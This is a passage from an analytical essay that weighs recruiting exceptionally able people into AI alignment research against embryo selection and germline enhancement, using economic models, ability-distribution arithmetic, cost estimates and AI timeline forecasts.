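So far this seems to happen to a small minority. When asked about his figures, Clay estimated that 4.5 percent of the alumni, or about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams, though some of them may do policy or security work. In an earlier MATS survey, three alumni said they were working on AI capabilities. One of them described the work as alignment and pretraining (the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text). Where scholars hope to work may be a better guide to the future than either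 number. Most of the scholars in MATS's 2024 extension hoped to join a leading AI company, although none of those who planned to had clearly succeeded by that December.

If 80 percent of alumni work on safety and 4.5 percent on capabilities, there are about 18 safety researchers for each capability researcher. The programme would then be harmful overall only if the average capability researcher did more than about 18 times as much harm as the average safety researcher did good. However, the 80 percent includes people on AI companies' own safety teams, and critics doubt that all such work reduces danger, since making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

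Defenders of fellowships can also reply that the companies would have hired somebody else anyway. That is largely true for an ordinary engineer, but much less so for a lost Einstein, whom a company would probably never have found and could not easily replace. So as a talent search gets better at finding such people, it matters more where they end up working.

General scholarships carry more of this risk than alignment fellowships, because they don't select for concern about AI safety. A funder could reduce it by offering interested scholars paid alignment work before they look for their first job. A requirement to stay in the field would be hard to enforce, and the line between safety and capability work is too blurred to define in a contract.

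## How many able people are missing and how able the best could be

Nobody can count the people who could have become researchers but didn't, so economists estimate the loss with models. They set rules for who gets trained and how research raises incomes, adjust them until the results resemble real data, and then remove a barrier to see how much incomes rise. This gives an estimate of what lost talent might cost an economy, but estimating how many exceptional people a search could find takes a separate and much rougher calculation.

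### Rich families and scarce training places

Celik (2023), in *Does the Cream Always Rise to the Top?*, calculated the average income and education for each surname in the 1930 American census, then measured how common the surname was among people who received US patents between 1975 and 2008, relative to the whole population. Surnames with incomes one standard deviation higher in 1930 scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on this measure. Education in 1930 made no difference once he accounted for income. Among inventors, however, those whose surnames had higher average education in 1930 had more patents and citations, while 1930 income predicted almost nothing.

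Celik infers that money helps people become inventors, while education and the inherited ability that tends to go with it make them good inventors. This is a lot to infer from surnames, because the 1930 census did not ask about income or years of schooling. Both measures must therefore be based on the occupations of people two or three generations removed from the inventors. In Finland, where records link inventors to their own parents, parents' education explained much of the apparent advantage from income. Inventors with rich surnames were also no worse than others, whereas we might expect them to be worse if mediocre heirs were taking the places of abler people.

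In Celik's model, young adults compete for a fixed number of training places. Each person gets a score:

(1 − *ν*) × productivity + *ν* × credential spending + luck.

Productivity depends on inherited ability and schooling. Credential spending covers expenses such as admissions advisers, private tutors and repeat attempts at entrance tests, and Celik assumes it makes nobody a better inventor. One New York firm charged a client $1.5 million for help with applications. People with the top 11.6 percent of scores win a place, matching the share of Americans with graduate degrees. The model fits the surname pattern best when *ν*, the weight on credential spending, is 0.89.

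If *ν* fell to zero, the average inherited ability of people who got training would rise by 23 percent, and economic growth would rise from 2.00 to 2.21 percent a year. After 50 years, the economy would be about 11 percent larger than otherwise. Celik estimates that the change would be worth as much as a 5.93 percent rise in everyone's consumption.

The result depends mainly on how much weight credential spending carries and on the assumption that this spending is useless. If an expensive tutor also teaches some mathematics, less talent is wasted. The result also depends on how strongly children inherit ability. When Celik assumed a weaker link between parents' and children's earnings, the gain in growth rose to 0.29 percentage points, because more of the most able children were then born into poorer families.

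### Missing women inventors

Women were 14 percent of American inventors in 2023. *The Lost Marie Curies and Foregone Economic Growth* (Brouillette, 2025) estimates what the country loses as a result. It assumes that women and men have the same spread of inventive talent, and considers three barriers: lower pay for women's research, career setbacks from having children, and a lack of exposure to inventing.

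Like Chetty and colleagues, Brouillette reasons that if low pay were the main barrier, female inventors would be clearly better than male ones. Female inventors are only slightly more productive, which implies a barrier equivalent to a 3.3 percent tax on their earnings. Mothers in research work 4.5 percent fewer hours than women without children, which is also too little to explain the gender gap. Brouillette attributes the rest to exposure and calculates that 79 percent of women never get the chance to consider research.

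Removing all three barriers would increase the total amount of research talent at work by 49 percent. Brouillette assumes that income per person rises roughly with the cube root of that total, so income would end up 14.2 percent higher, though half of the gain would take 76 years to arrive. Nearly all of the gain would come from better researchers rather than more of them, as talented women replace the least talented men.

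This result depends mainly on exposure, which Brouillette doesn't measure directly. He attributes to it whatever remains after accounting for pay and children. When he assumed instead that the whole gap came from barriers that mostly deter less talented women, the gain fell to 3.6 percent. A lack of interest unrelated to talent would also leave female inventors about as good as male ones, so we can't tell from their productivity whether women lack interest or exposure. The claim that America could have four times as many inventors has the same weakness.

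The choice of growth theory matters almost as much. In Celik's model, better inventors permanently raise the economy's growth rate. In Brouillette's, new ideas get harder to find, so growth eventually returns to its old rate at a higher level of income. That income gain ranges from about 2 to 27 percent, depending on how strongly research raises incomes. Brouillette also cites an earlier model by Einiö, Feng and Jaravel in which barriers to women reduce growth by 1.4 percentage points a year. Lost talent probably makes countries poorer, but these models give little idea of how much.

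### From eight billion people to a few hundred recruits

People who want to solve alignment care more about how many exceptional people they could recruit than about national income. If ability follows a normal curve, about 260,000 of the world's 8.3 billion people are more than 4 SDs above the average. About 2,400 are above 5 SDs and eight are above 6. The expected number above 7 is 0.01, so the world would need almost a hundred times as many people to expect one.

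Most of the 260,000 are too old, too young or too hard to reach. The shares in this calculation are guesses, apart from the first, which roughly matches the world's age structure:

| Step | Share kept | Left above 4 SDs | Left above 5 SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive | | 260,000 | 2,400 |
| Aged 15 to 29 | 23% | 60,000 | 550 |
| Finish secondary school | 60% | 36,000 | 330 |
| Willing to work on alignment | 5% | 1,800 | 16 |
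| A search can find them | 20% | 360 | 3 |

A search on these assumptions would find about 360 people above 4 SDs, compared with the roughly 600 people who worked on technical AI safety in 2025. The total would be about 70 if 2 percent were willing and 10 percent findable, and about 1,450 if 10 percent were willing and 40 percent findable. Once a search had found these 360, each new year group would supply about 24 more, the same order of magnitude as the 11 extra mathematicians a year that closing the olympiad gaps would produce.

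Many of these 360 people are not lost Einsteins, including students at Cambridge or MIT who will do research anyway, just not in alignment. The 24,000 people whom the table removes because they don't finish secondary school fit the definition best. That number is probably too high, since very able children are more likely than others to stay at school. But it suggests that most of the loss happens before the end of secondary school, where a search for alignment researchers can do least in the next few years.

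The share of people who are willing may be the easiest to change. *Recruit the World's best for AGI Alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests inviting people at the one-in-a-million level, about 4.75 SDs above the mean, and offering them enormous sums. If money raised the willing share from 5 to 20 percent, the search would find about 1,450 people instead of 360. Yudkowsky doubts that people hired this way would do great alignment work, so the extra recruits might contribute less than the first 360.

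On the same curve, the ablest person alive should be about 6.3 SDs above average. If half of humanity lacked the opportunity to do research, whatever their ability, the ablest person in that half would be at about 6.2 SDs. So the best of the lost Einsteins are probably almost as able as the best people anywhere. A search would be very unlikely to find the ablest of them, though. The ablest of the 360 recruits would be at about 5.2 SDs, or an IQ of 178.

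### Why the curve is unreliable so far out

IQ scores follow a normal curve partly because test makers rank people by raw score and then assign IQs that fit the curve. This works well near the middle, where there are plenty of people to rank. But if a test maker tries out a test on 2,000 people, there is only about a 1 in 16 chance that any of them is more than 4 SDs above the mean, and almost no chance that any is more than 6 SDs above it.

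Small errors in the assumed spread therefore greatly change the expected number of people at the extremes. If the spread of ability were 10 percent wider, there would be about 200 people above 6 SDs instead of eight, and the expected number above 7 SDs would rise from 0.01 to 0.8. If the spread were 10 percent narrower, there would be only about a one in ten chance that anyone alive was above 6 SDs. A mixture of groups that grew up in very different conditions might not follow a single normal curve.

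The phrase "7 SDs above the mean" is also hard to interpret. Someone at 4 SDs is more able than all but about one person in 32,000, which a large enough study could check. Seven SDs would be a rank of about one in a trillion, which nobody can check because only a little over 100 billion people have ever lived. Advocates of enhancement must mean that someone at 7 SDs would be as far beyond someone at 6 as someone at 6 is beyond someone at 5. But IQ points come from ranks, so equal steps on the scale may not be equal steps in the ability to solve problems.

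### Ability lost before any search can begin

Lead, iodine deficiency and severe malnutrition can permanently harm a young child's brain. A search for talented teenagers comes too late for children who have lost ability this way. They would score lower, and nobody would know they could have been exceptional.

Even a small drop in average IQ greatly reduces the number of people at the top. Suppose lead lowers the IQ of every child in a region by 3 points, or 0.2 SDs. A child who would have been 4.1 SDs above the mean is then at 3.9. The region ends up with 58 percent fewer people above 4 SDs and 65 percent fewer above 5 SDs.

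Preventing this might be very cheap. In a discussion of Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area*, a commenter claimed, without giving a source, that the charity Lead Exposure Elimination Project can raise IQ for less than $1 a point. Benson-Tilsen replied that the work should be a high priority if this is true. He still prefers enhancement because he thinks humanity most needs more people of extreme ability, and because a country can remove its lead only once.

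In his overview of enhancement methods, he also argues that getting rid of lead would not raise humanity's maximum intelligence much. He is right, since the most able person in the region above would gain only 3 points, like everyone else. But the region would have 2.4 times as many people above 4 SDs, which would be a large gain if people at that level can make progress on alignment. The gain would come slowly, since a baby protected from lead today will not be doing research for about 20 years.

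### Whether alignment needs people abler than anyone alive

Benson-Tilsen thinks a few hundred people at 4 SDs would not be enough. He expects alignment to involve philosophical problems that nobody now alive could solve in the few decades available, and he wants many people at 7 SDs to work on them. If he is right, talent search cannot replace enhancement, because almost certainly nobody alive is at that level.

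Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar but vaguer claim. They want people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann, but they don't define a step, and neither Einstein nor von Neumann has a reliable IQ score to measure from. They hope such people would notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting clever but wrong ideas to work. These people would still make mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident on unfamiliar problems.

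Neither argument includes evidence for a threshold. Benson-Tilsen calls his view a conviction. He would not go beyond 7 SDs because larger changes to how people develop carry more risk, but he has no data showing that 6 would be too low. In his essay on enhancement and existential risk, he also uses a "reversal test". He argues that hardly anyone thinks making people less intelligent would make AI safer, and today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, so more intelligence would probably help. This is a reasonable argument for adding ability, but it supports both recruiting people at 5 SDs and creating people at 7.

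The olympiad records offer a little evidence on whether extra ability keeps helping. Even among IMO contestants, higher scorers were more likely to become mathematicians. This supports the advocates, since ability does not seem to stop mattering above some modest level. But the likelihood rose only gradually with score, and scores explained little of the difference in later careers. The records also provide no evidence about people far more able than the best contestants.

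The failure of alignment researchers so far is also weak evidence that the ablest living people would fail. The field is small, and few of its researchers work mainly on theory. Nobody knows how many of the world's 2,400 people above 5 SDs have ever spent a year on the problem, but it could easily be fewer than ten.

The ability needed also seems to depend on how much time researchers have and whether they can learn from mistakes. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that none of the difficulties he lists is impossible for ordinary human science with 100 years and unlimited retries. Elsewhere he guesses that ordinary researchers with 100 years would settle on a false solution. The two statements are consistent if retries matter more than time. In that case, a safe way to test alignment ideas would lower the ability needed, perhaps to a level that living people can reach.

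*Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, a 2026 essay in favour of enhancement, compares solving alignment within 15 years to the ancient Greeks trying to reach the moon in the same time. The comparison conveys how hard the problem might be, but it does not show that intelligence is what's missing. The Greeks had Archimedes, but they lacked calculus, modern chemistry and metallurgy, and large-scale industry, which took many generations to build. A few Greeks 7 SDs above the mean in intelligence would probably not have reached the moon either.

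### What IQ leaves out

Benson-Tilsen does not equate IQ with the ability to solve alignment. His list of what the work requires includes creativity, wisdom, taste and judgement, and he calls IQ "a very imperfect but measurable and sufficient proxy". What enhancement could achieve depends heavily on how good a proxy IQ is.

Suppose IQ has a correlation of 0.6 with the ability needed for alignment research. People with IQs 7 SDs above average would then average 4.2 SDs above the mean in that ability (0.6 × 7), and only about one in six of them would be above 5 SDs. The world already has about 2,400 people above 5 SDs in that ability, although many of them may have less remarkable IQs. A talent search has the advantage that it can judge people by their work, whereas parents choosing an embryo have only a genetic prediction.

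Advocates of enhancement accept part of this. The 2026 essay says that wisdom, sanity, persistence and philosophical insight will probably be harder to increase than intelligence. Some of these qualities may have to arise by chance, so the essay calls for enhancement to become common enough that some enhanced people have them all. If one person in a thousand had the right combination of these other qualities at every IQ level, a programme that produced 100 enhanced people would have about a 10% chance of including one. Among people alive today, about 260 with IQs more than 4 SDs above the mean would have that combination, including two or three above 5 SDs.

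Benson-Tilsen replies that judgement and wisdom are themselves difficult mental tasks, so more brainpower should improve them too. He admits that very intelligent people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but he thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete, and that intelligence makes dangers more concrete by helping people see the consequences. For example, most people would refuse a needle that had just been used on someone with HIV, because they understand how an invisible virus spreads.

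There is only modest historical evidence that genius protects people from fooling themselves. Isaac Newton spent decades on alchemy, the field Yudkowsky and Soares use as their example of self-deception. Einstein spent much of his later life on a unified theory that did not work. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that this is why they want people beyond Einstein's level. They may be right, but they would be predicting that a weakness still present in the ablest people in history will mostly disappear in people one or two steps above them.

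### Many able people or a few exceptional ones

Both of the economists' models assume that talent adds up. In Brouillette's, two researchers who are each half as talented as a third together produce as much as the third. He also assumes that talent is very unequal, with about one researcher in 18 at least ten times as productive as the least productive one. Even so, about 50 of the least productive together match the average researcher in that top group. If alignment worked like this, enough people at 4 or 5 SDs could make up for the lack of anyone at 7, and how many would depend on how steeply productivity rises with ability. But Brouillette was modelling patents across a whole economy, where thousands of separate inventions each add something.

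Alignment may depend on one or two crucial ideas. Suppose each person at 5 SDs has a one in 1,000 chance of finding such an idea in a career. If a thousand of them worked independently, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one would find it. If each person's chance is zero, adding more people doesn't help. Benson-Tilsen's claim about 7 SDs amounts to saying that the chance is close to zero for everyone now alive. But with only a few hundred researchers in the field, a chance of one in 1,000 would look much the same.

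A group also has to recognise the right idea once someone has it. If the same thousand people each had a one in ten chance of producing a wrong idea that convinced their colleagues, they would produce about 100 convincing mistakes and one real solution. Yudkowsky similarly complains that a billion dollars would produce mostly noise. Recognising the right idea is a more serious problem for talent search than the shortage of people at 7 SDs, because recruiting more people increases the number of mistakes as fast as it increases the chance of success.

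*United We Align*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses the opposite hope, citing Foldit, an online game in which ordinary players worked together on puzzles about protein shapes and did better than researchers and their algorithms. Foldit worked because the computer scored every attempt, so players could tell at once when they had made progress and build on each other's solutions. Alignment has no such score, though parts of it might acquire one, for example if researchers could state a problem precisely enough for others to check a proof. A large group would be much more useful for those parts.

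Benson-Tilsen doubts that better ways of working together can close the gap. He argues that people cannot see or fully describe how they think, so they struggle to pass on a good method of thinking or correct a bad one. This is a fair objection to teaching wisdom, but it is less convincing for research results, which researchers share all the time. A student today can use general relativity without being able to discover it, and a team at 5 SDs could build on ideas that none of its members would have had alone.

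Yudkowsky and Soares, who advocate enhancement, want a large number of enhanced researchers rather than a few lone geniuses, with years or decades to work after AI development has stopped. The same pause would give living researchers just as much time, and they could start immediately.

Talent search could also help to test the claim that living people are not able enough. A funder could pay 20 or 30 people from the far end of the ability range to work on alignment theory for five years. Yudkowsky says that the field lacks people who can notice fatal difficulties for themselves, so the test could be whether the recruits kept finding serious flaws that established researchers had missed but accepted once shown. The funder would not need to judge whether the recruits had solved the problem, and a flaw is usually easier to recognise once someone has pointed it out. The case for needing people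 at 7 SDs would be weaker if the recruits kept finding such flaws and stronger if they found none. Either result would come well before the first enhanced children grew up.

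## Cost and speed compared with creating enhanced people

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already choose among their embryos by predicted IQ, with an expected gain of about 7 points. Benson-Tilsen hopes for a gain of 7 standard deviations, or 105 points. A gain that large would require germline engineering, which means changing or recombining the DNA in eggs, sperm or embryos on a scale that nobody has yet managed. Talent search is faster than either method. Whether it is also cheaper depends on how many enhanced children the development costs would be spread across, and on how soon dangerous AI arrives.

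### Embryo selection today

To compare embryos, a clinic removes a few cells from each one and a laboratory reads their DNA. A company then adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a polygenic score, and the parents choose which embryo to transfer. Two American startups, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, began offering IQ predictions for embryos in 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, which discloses a conflict of interest involving Herasight, reports that the company claims a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points, with 6 for couples who have five embryos.

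Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026) describes a model that Nucleus published in September 2026. Nucleus tested it on about 40,000 siblings and found that it explained about 19 percent of the variation in their cognitive scores. For a set of ten embryos, the model projects an average difference of 14.3 points between the highest and lowest scorers. Parents would gain only about half of that, 7.2 points, because without the test they would have picked an average embryo, not the lowest-scoring one.

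The 7.2 points can be roughly reproduced from the 19 percent. Embryos from the same parents have about half the genetic variation of the whole population, so their predicted IQs have an SD of

15 × √(0.19 / 2) = 4.6 points.

Most couples have at most ten embryos. The highest of ten random draws from a normal curve is on average 1.54 SDs above the mean, which is a gain of about 7 points when the SD is 4.6 points. Choosing from 100 embryos would raise the gain to only about 12 points, and from 1,000 to about 15.

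The scores have improved a lot. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, estimated that using the best score of 2016 to choose among ten embryos would gain about 3 points, and that scores based on the common variants researchers could then measure would gain at most about 9. If that limit is roughly right, better scores alone will not add much more.

All these projections are based on adults who have already taken tests, and nobody has followed children born from selected embryos to see how clever they become. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ, and Nucleus said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine says polygenic screening isn't ready for clinical use. *The Myth of the Designer Baby*, an article by bioethicists in Scientific American, compares Nucleus to Theranos,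 the fraudulent blood-testing company.

Some of this criticism matters more to parents than to a funder. Al Majalla's *How much would you pay for a smarter baby?* (2026) quotes the geneticist Kevin Mitchell, who points out that selection works across many offspring but may not have the desired result for a single child. Someone who wants more able researchers in 2050 cares about the average over many children. The tests on siblings are fairly good evidence that this average gain is above zero, since siblings share a home and differ in their genes by chance. But 7 points is probably too high an estimate for most couples, who have fewer embryos, and for couples without European ancestry, for whom the scores work less well.

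The Independent's *Silicon Valley executives are spending up to $50,000 to screen embryos* lists screening prices from about $6,000 to $50,000. An IVF cycle in America costs another $15,000 to $20,000, according to Al Majalla, and some couples need several.

Selection does not produce people more capable than anyone alive, even when the parents are exceptional. If both parents have an IQ of 145 and the heritability of IQ is 0.6, their children would average about 127, because part of the parents' advantage came from luck and circumstances that they don't pass on. Selection that adds 7 points would raise that average to 134, still below the parents.

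### What germline engineering still lacks

In his *FAQ* on whether AI will arrive too soon for reprogenetics to help, Benson-Tilsen describes a two-part route he thinks would work. Both parts need advances in stem cell biology.

One part of creating enhanced people is building a genome with far more favourable variants than any embryo would have by chance. Laboratories might put cells through several rounds of the genetic shuffling that normally happens when eggs and sperm form, keeping the best cells each time. They might instead combine the best copies of individual chromosomes from different cells, or edit many variants one after another.

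The other part is turning the result into a healthy embryo. Cells carry chemical marks on their DNA that switch genes on and off, and those marks have to be right for an embryo to develop. Benson-Tilsen's main candidate for this step is in vitro gametogenesis, growing eggs or sperm from other cells in a dish.

Embryo editing has made progress with single genes. Scientists at Columbia University changed the genomes of human embryos with base editing, which avoids the chromosome damage that older CRISPR cuts caused (Moran, 2026, *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome*). A New York company, Origin Genomics, wants to repair genes that cause disease (Stein, 2026, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*). Raising intelligence would mean editing hundreds of variants in the same genome, each with a tiny effect. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight told SynBioBeta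 that editing many sites at once "may be quite a few years away" (*Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*). The United States has also had a de facto ban on editing embryos for pregnancy since 2016.

Benson-Tilsen argues that reprogenetics probably doesn't need trials that follow children to adulthood, because billions of living people already show which variants go with higher intelligence. This is reasonable for modest gains but much less convincing for a gain of 7 SDs, or 105 IQ points. With a score like Nucleus's, each SD on the score adds about 6.5 IQ points, so that gain would need a genome about 16 SDs above average on the score. Even a score that explained half of the variation in IQ would need about 10. Nobody in any genetic database is close to either figure, and the small effects that add up among ordinary people may not keep adding up that far from the average.

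Editing also requires knowing which genetic variants raise IQ. A variant can be correlated with high IQ merely because it lies near one that raises it. Parents who select an embryo with the first variant usually get both, but editing only the first has no effect on IQ.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably drop reprogenetics for an adult project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but he knows of no method that he has strong reason to think would work in adults. Adult brains are less flexible than children's and hard to reach with drugs, cells or electrodes. Each experiment might take a year and yield a single data point. He expects developing such a method to take decades.

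### How long each route takes

A trained adult could be doing useful alignment research within months, or within about two years if they have to change fields. Teenagers need roughly five to ten years. A sixteen-year-old who finishes two more years of school, a three-year degree and a fellowship could start at about 22, and one who takes a doctorate first would start several years later.

Benson-Tilsen estimates that an enhanced child would start contributing 15 to 20 years or more after birth. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* estimates 20 to 25 years, which seems more realistic for most children, including very gifted ones, though a few prodigies might contribute earlier.

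| Programme starting in December 2026 | Wait | First useful research |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain an adult researcher | a few months to 2 years | 2027–2028 |
| Support a teenager | 5 to 10 years | 2031–2036 |
| Select an embryo for IQ | 20 to 25 years from birth | 2047–2052 |
| Engineer a genome, if development takes ten years | 30 to 35 years | 2057–2062 |

The ten years in the last row are a guess. Money could shorten the development time, and so could AI that speeds up biology, but neither would make a child grow up faster.

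### The cost of one more researcher

For any programme that supports people, the cost of each additional alignment researcher is

*C* / (*a* × *b*),

where *C* is the cost per person supported, *a* is the chance that the person goes into alignment, and *b* is the chance that someone who does would not have done so without the programme. A BIG scholarship costs up to $267,000. If one scholar in ten went into alignment, and half of those would have done so anyway, the cost would be $267,000 / (0.1 × 0.5) = $5.3 million.

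| Programme | *C* | *a* | *b* | Cost per additional researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarship | $267,000 | 10% | 50% | $5.3 million |
| Scholarship, few choose alignment | $267,000 | 2% | 50% | $26.7 million |
| Scholarship, counting only the charities' share | $93,000 | 10% | 50% | $1.9 million |
| Scholarship for students already keen on alignment | $267,000 | 40% | 70% | $950,000 |
| Fellowship | $50,000 | 80% | 50% | $125,000 |
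| Fellowship, most would have entered anyway | $50,000 | 80% | 10% | $625,000 |
| Fellowship for medallists whose degrees others funded | $60,000 | 30% | 80% | $250,000 |

The values of *a* and *b* are guesses, apart from the 80 percent of fellowship alumni who stay in the field. They matter far more than the price of the degree. A scholarship fund could cut its cost per alignment researcher to less than a fifth by choosing students who already want to work on the problem, and no discount from a university would come close to that. (The earlier figure of $4.4 million for a scholarship assumed that one in 20 would enter the field and that none of them would have done so anyway.)

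Fellowships look much more expensive to a funder who wants only exceptional people. A programme the size of MATS might admit someone 4 SDs above its average applicant once in every 21 intakes, which would cost about $126 million at $50,000 a fellow. The other 2,500 fellows are worth something too, and a programme that recruited directly from olympiads should do better.

### The same sum for enhanced people

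Enhanced people may also choose another career, so their cost needs the same two divisors. It also has to include the cost of developing the technology and the chance that it never works. If *D* is the development cost, *p* the chance of success and *n* the number of enhanced children, the cost per additional researcher is

*D* / (*p* × *n* × *a* × *b*) + *C* / (*a* × *b*).

Suppose development costs $500 million and has an even chance of success. Each child then costs $70,000, about the price of an IVF cycle and the most expensive screening today. Suppose also that one in ten of the children goes into alignment, and that none of these could have done the same work without enhancement, so *b* is 1. With 1,000 children, each researcher costs $10 million for development and $700,000 for the clinic, or $10.7 million in total. With 10,000 children, the total falls to $1.7 million.

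So enhancement could be cheaper per researcher than scholarships if many families used it. Much of the money would also come from parents and investors. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* points out that the technology for preventing disease is almost identical to that for raising intelligence, which gives companies a reason to develop it regardless of what happens in AI. A philanthropist might need to pay for only a few neglected steps. But the $500 million figure is invented, and biotechnology often costs more than its advocates expect.

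Embryo selection would cost little more to develop, but it produces very few exceptional people. Among 100,000 children with an expected average IQ of 100, about three would be more than 4 SDs above the mean. If all their parents had ten embryos and chose the highest scorer, the number would rise to about 14. Screening would cost roughly $56 million for each of the 11 extra people if the price were $6,000 a birth, or $470 million if it were $50,000. The cost per alignment researcher is that figure divided by the chance that such a person goes into alignment.

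The result depends heavily on the parents. If their children would have averaged 115 without selection, with the same spread, selection would add one person above 4 SDs for about every 300 births, at a cost of $1.8 million to $15 million. About 100,000 American babies were born through IVF in 2024, so selecting all of them for IQ would add about 11 such people a year if their average would otherwise have been 100. Under the earlier guesses about age, schooling and willingness, a worldwide talent search would find about 24 a year, all already interested in alignment.

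### How much time there is

Enhancement is slow, so its value depends on how long dangerous AI takes to arrive. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). Its forecasters all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, only trained adults could contribute in time.

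Benson-Tilsen thinks nobody should be more than about 80 percent confident that AI able to take over the world will arrive within 15 years. He argues that current systems are skilled mainly where people have left plenty of examples to copy, and that they still learn from data far less efficiently than humans do. He therefore considers the rapid rise in test scores weak evidence that researchers have found the ideas needed for general intelligence. He also expects AI to speed up coding much more than it speeds up the most important research.

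The first of these arguments has become harder to defend. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had solved a decades-old problem about connecting networks as cheaply as possible, and had written that AI generated the main ideas. A model that finds the central idea for an open problem does more than reproduce answers people have already written. Benson-Tilsen could reply that a computer or an expert can check the answers to such problems, so it is easier to train a model to solve them than to invent new concepts.

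Evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company saw no significant speed-up in its overall progress. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the company, said in an interview that using AI to help build its successors had been a major factor in recent gains.

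Benson-Tilsen's case for enhancement doesn't require long timelines to be likely. If dangerous AI has the same chance *h* of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives between 40 and 50 years from now is

(1 − *h*)^40 − (1 − *h*)^50.

If enhanced people could make the world safe in 40 years instead of 50, the risk of extinction would fall by about 5 percentage points when the annual risk, *h*, is 5 percent, and by about 1 percentage point when *h* is 10 percent. These figures apply only if enhanced people succeed. If they had a one in five chance of success, the expected benefit would be a fifth as large.

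The same model gives the chance that each kind of recruit would be ready before dangerous AI arrives:

| Yearly chance of dangerous AI | Adult, 2 years | Teenager, 8 years | Selected child, 22 years | Engineered child, 32 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 66% | 32% | 19% |
| 10% | 81% | 43% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 25% | 0.4% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Unsure: 80% odds that it is 50%, 20% odds that it is 3% | 39% | 16% | 10% | 8% |

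In the last row, someone who mostly believes the short forecasts but thinks they might be mistaken should expect a teenager to be ready in time only about twice as often as an engineered child. This is because if a teenager has time to grow up, AI has usually turned out to be slow. So believing that AI will probably arrive soon is a strong reason to prefer trained adults to everyone else, but a weaker reason to prefer teenagers to children not yet conceived.

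Dividing the earlier costs by these chances shows how much time matters. With a yearly chance of 10 percent, an additional researcher who is ready in time costs about $154,000 through a fellowship, $12 million through a scholarship, and $310 million through germline engineering with 1,000 children. In the last row of the table, the same three costs are about $320,000, $33 million, and $140 million.

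### If AI development stops

Yudkowsky and Soares's plan starts with shutting down frontier AI development everywhere. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that enhancement can't work as a plan alongside AI development, because even people well beyond Einstein's level probably could not solve alignment fast enough while companies were competing to build superintelligence.

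A halt would also remove most of the speed advantage of talent search. If it lasted 40 years, a 25-year-old who joined the field now could spend a full career on alignment, and today's teenagers would have over 30 years. Children born after embryo selection next year could work for 15 to 20 years before the halt ended. Engineered children would have five to ten years if the technology took a decade to develop, so a few more years' delay could leave them almost no time.

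With decades available, ability matters more than speed. If living recruits are able enough, they could well finish the work before the first engineered child leaves school. But if the work needs people 7 SDs above the mean, living recruits would still not have succeeded after 40 years. A long halt would also let talent search reach children now too young or not yet born, and would give countries time to remove lead and improve schools.

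Nobody can guarantee that a halt would last. Benson-Tilsen compares it to bailing out a leaking boat, which gives the crew time to mend the hull but doesn't mend it. He argues that a pause is wasted if nobody works on a lasting solution, and that reaching such a solution a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. The argument applies equally to living researchers, who could start work before the halt began to fail.

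Yudkowsky and Soares say it is very uncertain whether enhancement would work. They call it the most promising option they know of and recommend that humanity pursue several paths that don't rely on AI.

### Whether AI researchers could replace both

If AI systems can soon do the work of the best human researchers, they might solve alignment before today's teenagers finish their degrees. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area* suggests making AI safe first and then using it to develop human enhancement much faster. Enhancement would then come too late to help solve alignment.

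Yudkowsky and Soares think this gets the order wrong. They argue that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would be intelligent enough to be dangerous, and that people would have no reliable way to check whether its solution was safe. Their argument is strongest for the parts of alignment that depend on judgement, and weaker where researchers can state a problem precisely enough for a proof checker to check the solution, as they increasingly do in mathematics.

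Even if AI takes over most of the work, someone has to decide which problems to give it and whether to trust the answers. Those jobs would need fewer people, but each would matter more. This favours searching for adults with unusually good judgement, who could be in place before the decisions are made. It weakens the case for programmes that train large numbers of people to run routine experiments, and even more so for any programme whose recruits start after 2045, because by then AI will either have settled the matter or have been stopped from doing so.

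### Ethical objections

Embryo selection could widen the gap between rich and poor. Live Science (2026) points out that most Americans cannot afford it, and that Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, does not cover IVF. Astral Codex Ten replies that rich families already buy tutors and better food, and that genetic sequencing has become far cheaper. However, IVF has not had a similar fall in price, and it still requires weeks of hormones and minor surgery.

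The scores also work best for white families. Herasight estimates that a couple with five embryos can cut their child's risk of diabetes by 47 percent if they have European ancestry and by 29 percent if they have African ancestry. So the groups that unequal schooling already leaves out of research would also gain least from embryo selection.

Some people object to creating enhanced people at all. One commenter on *New cause area* wrote that repeated discussion of eugenics drives away people from racial groups that have suffered under it, including people who would otherwise join the effective altruism movement. If this also happens in alignment, promoting enhancement could drive away some of the people a talent search is trying to recruit. Another commenter imagined Bulgarians adopting enhancement while Romanians banned it, and feared that Bulgarians would come to treat Romanians as inferior.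 Benson-Tilsen answers that enhanced children would vary so much, and overlap so much with others, that no clear group would form. That is plausible for gains of a few points, but less so for gains of 7 SDs.

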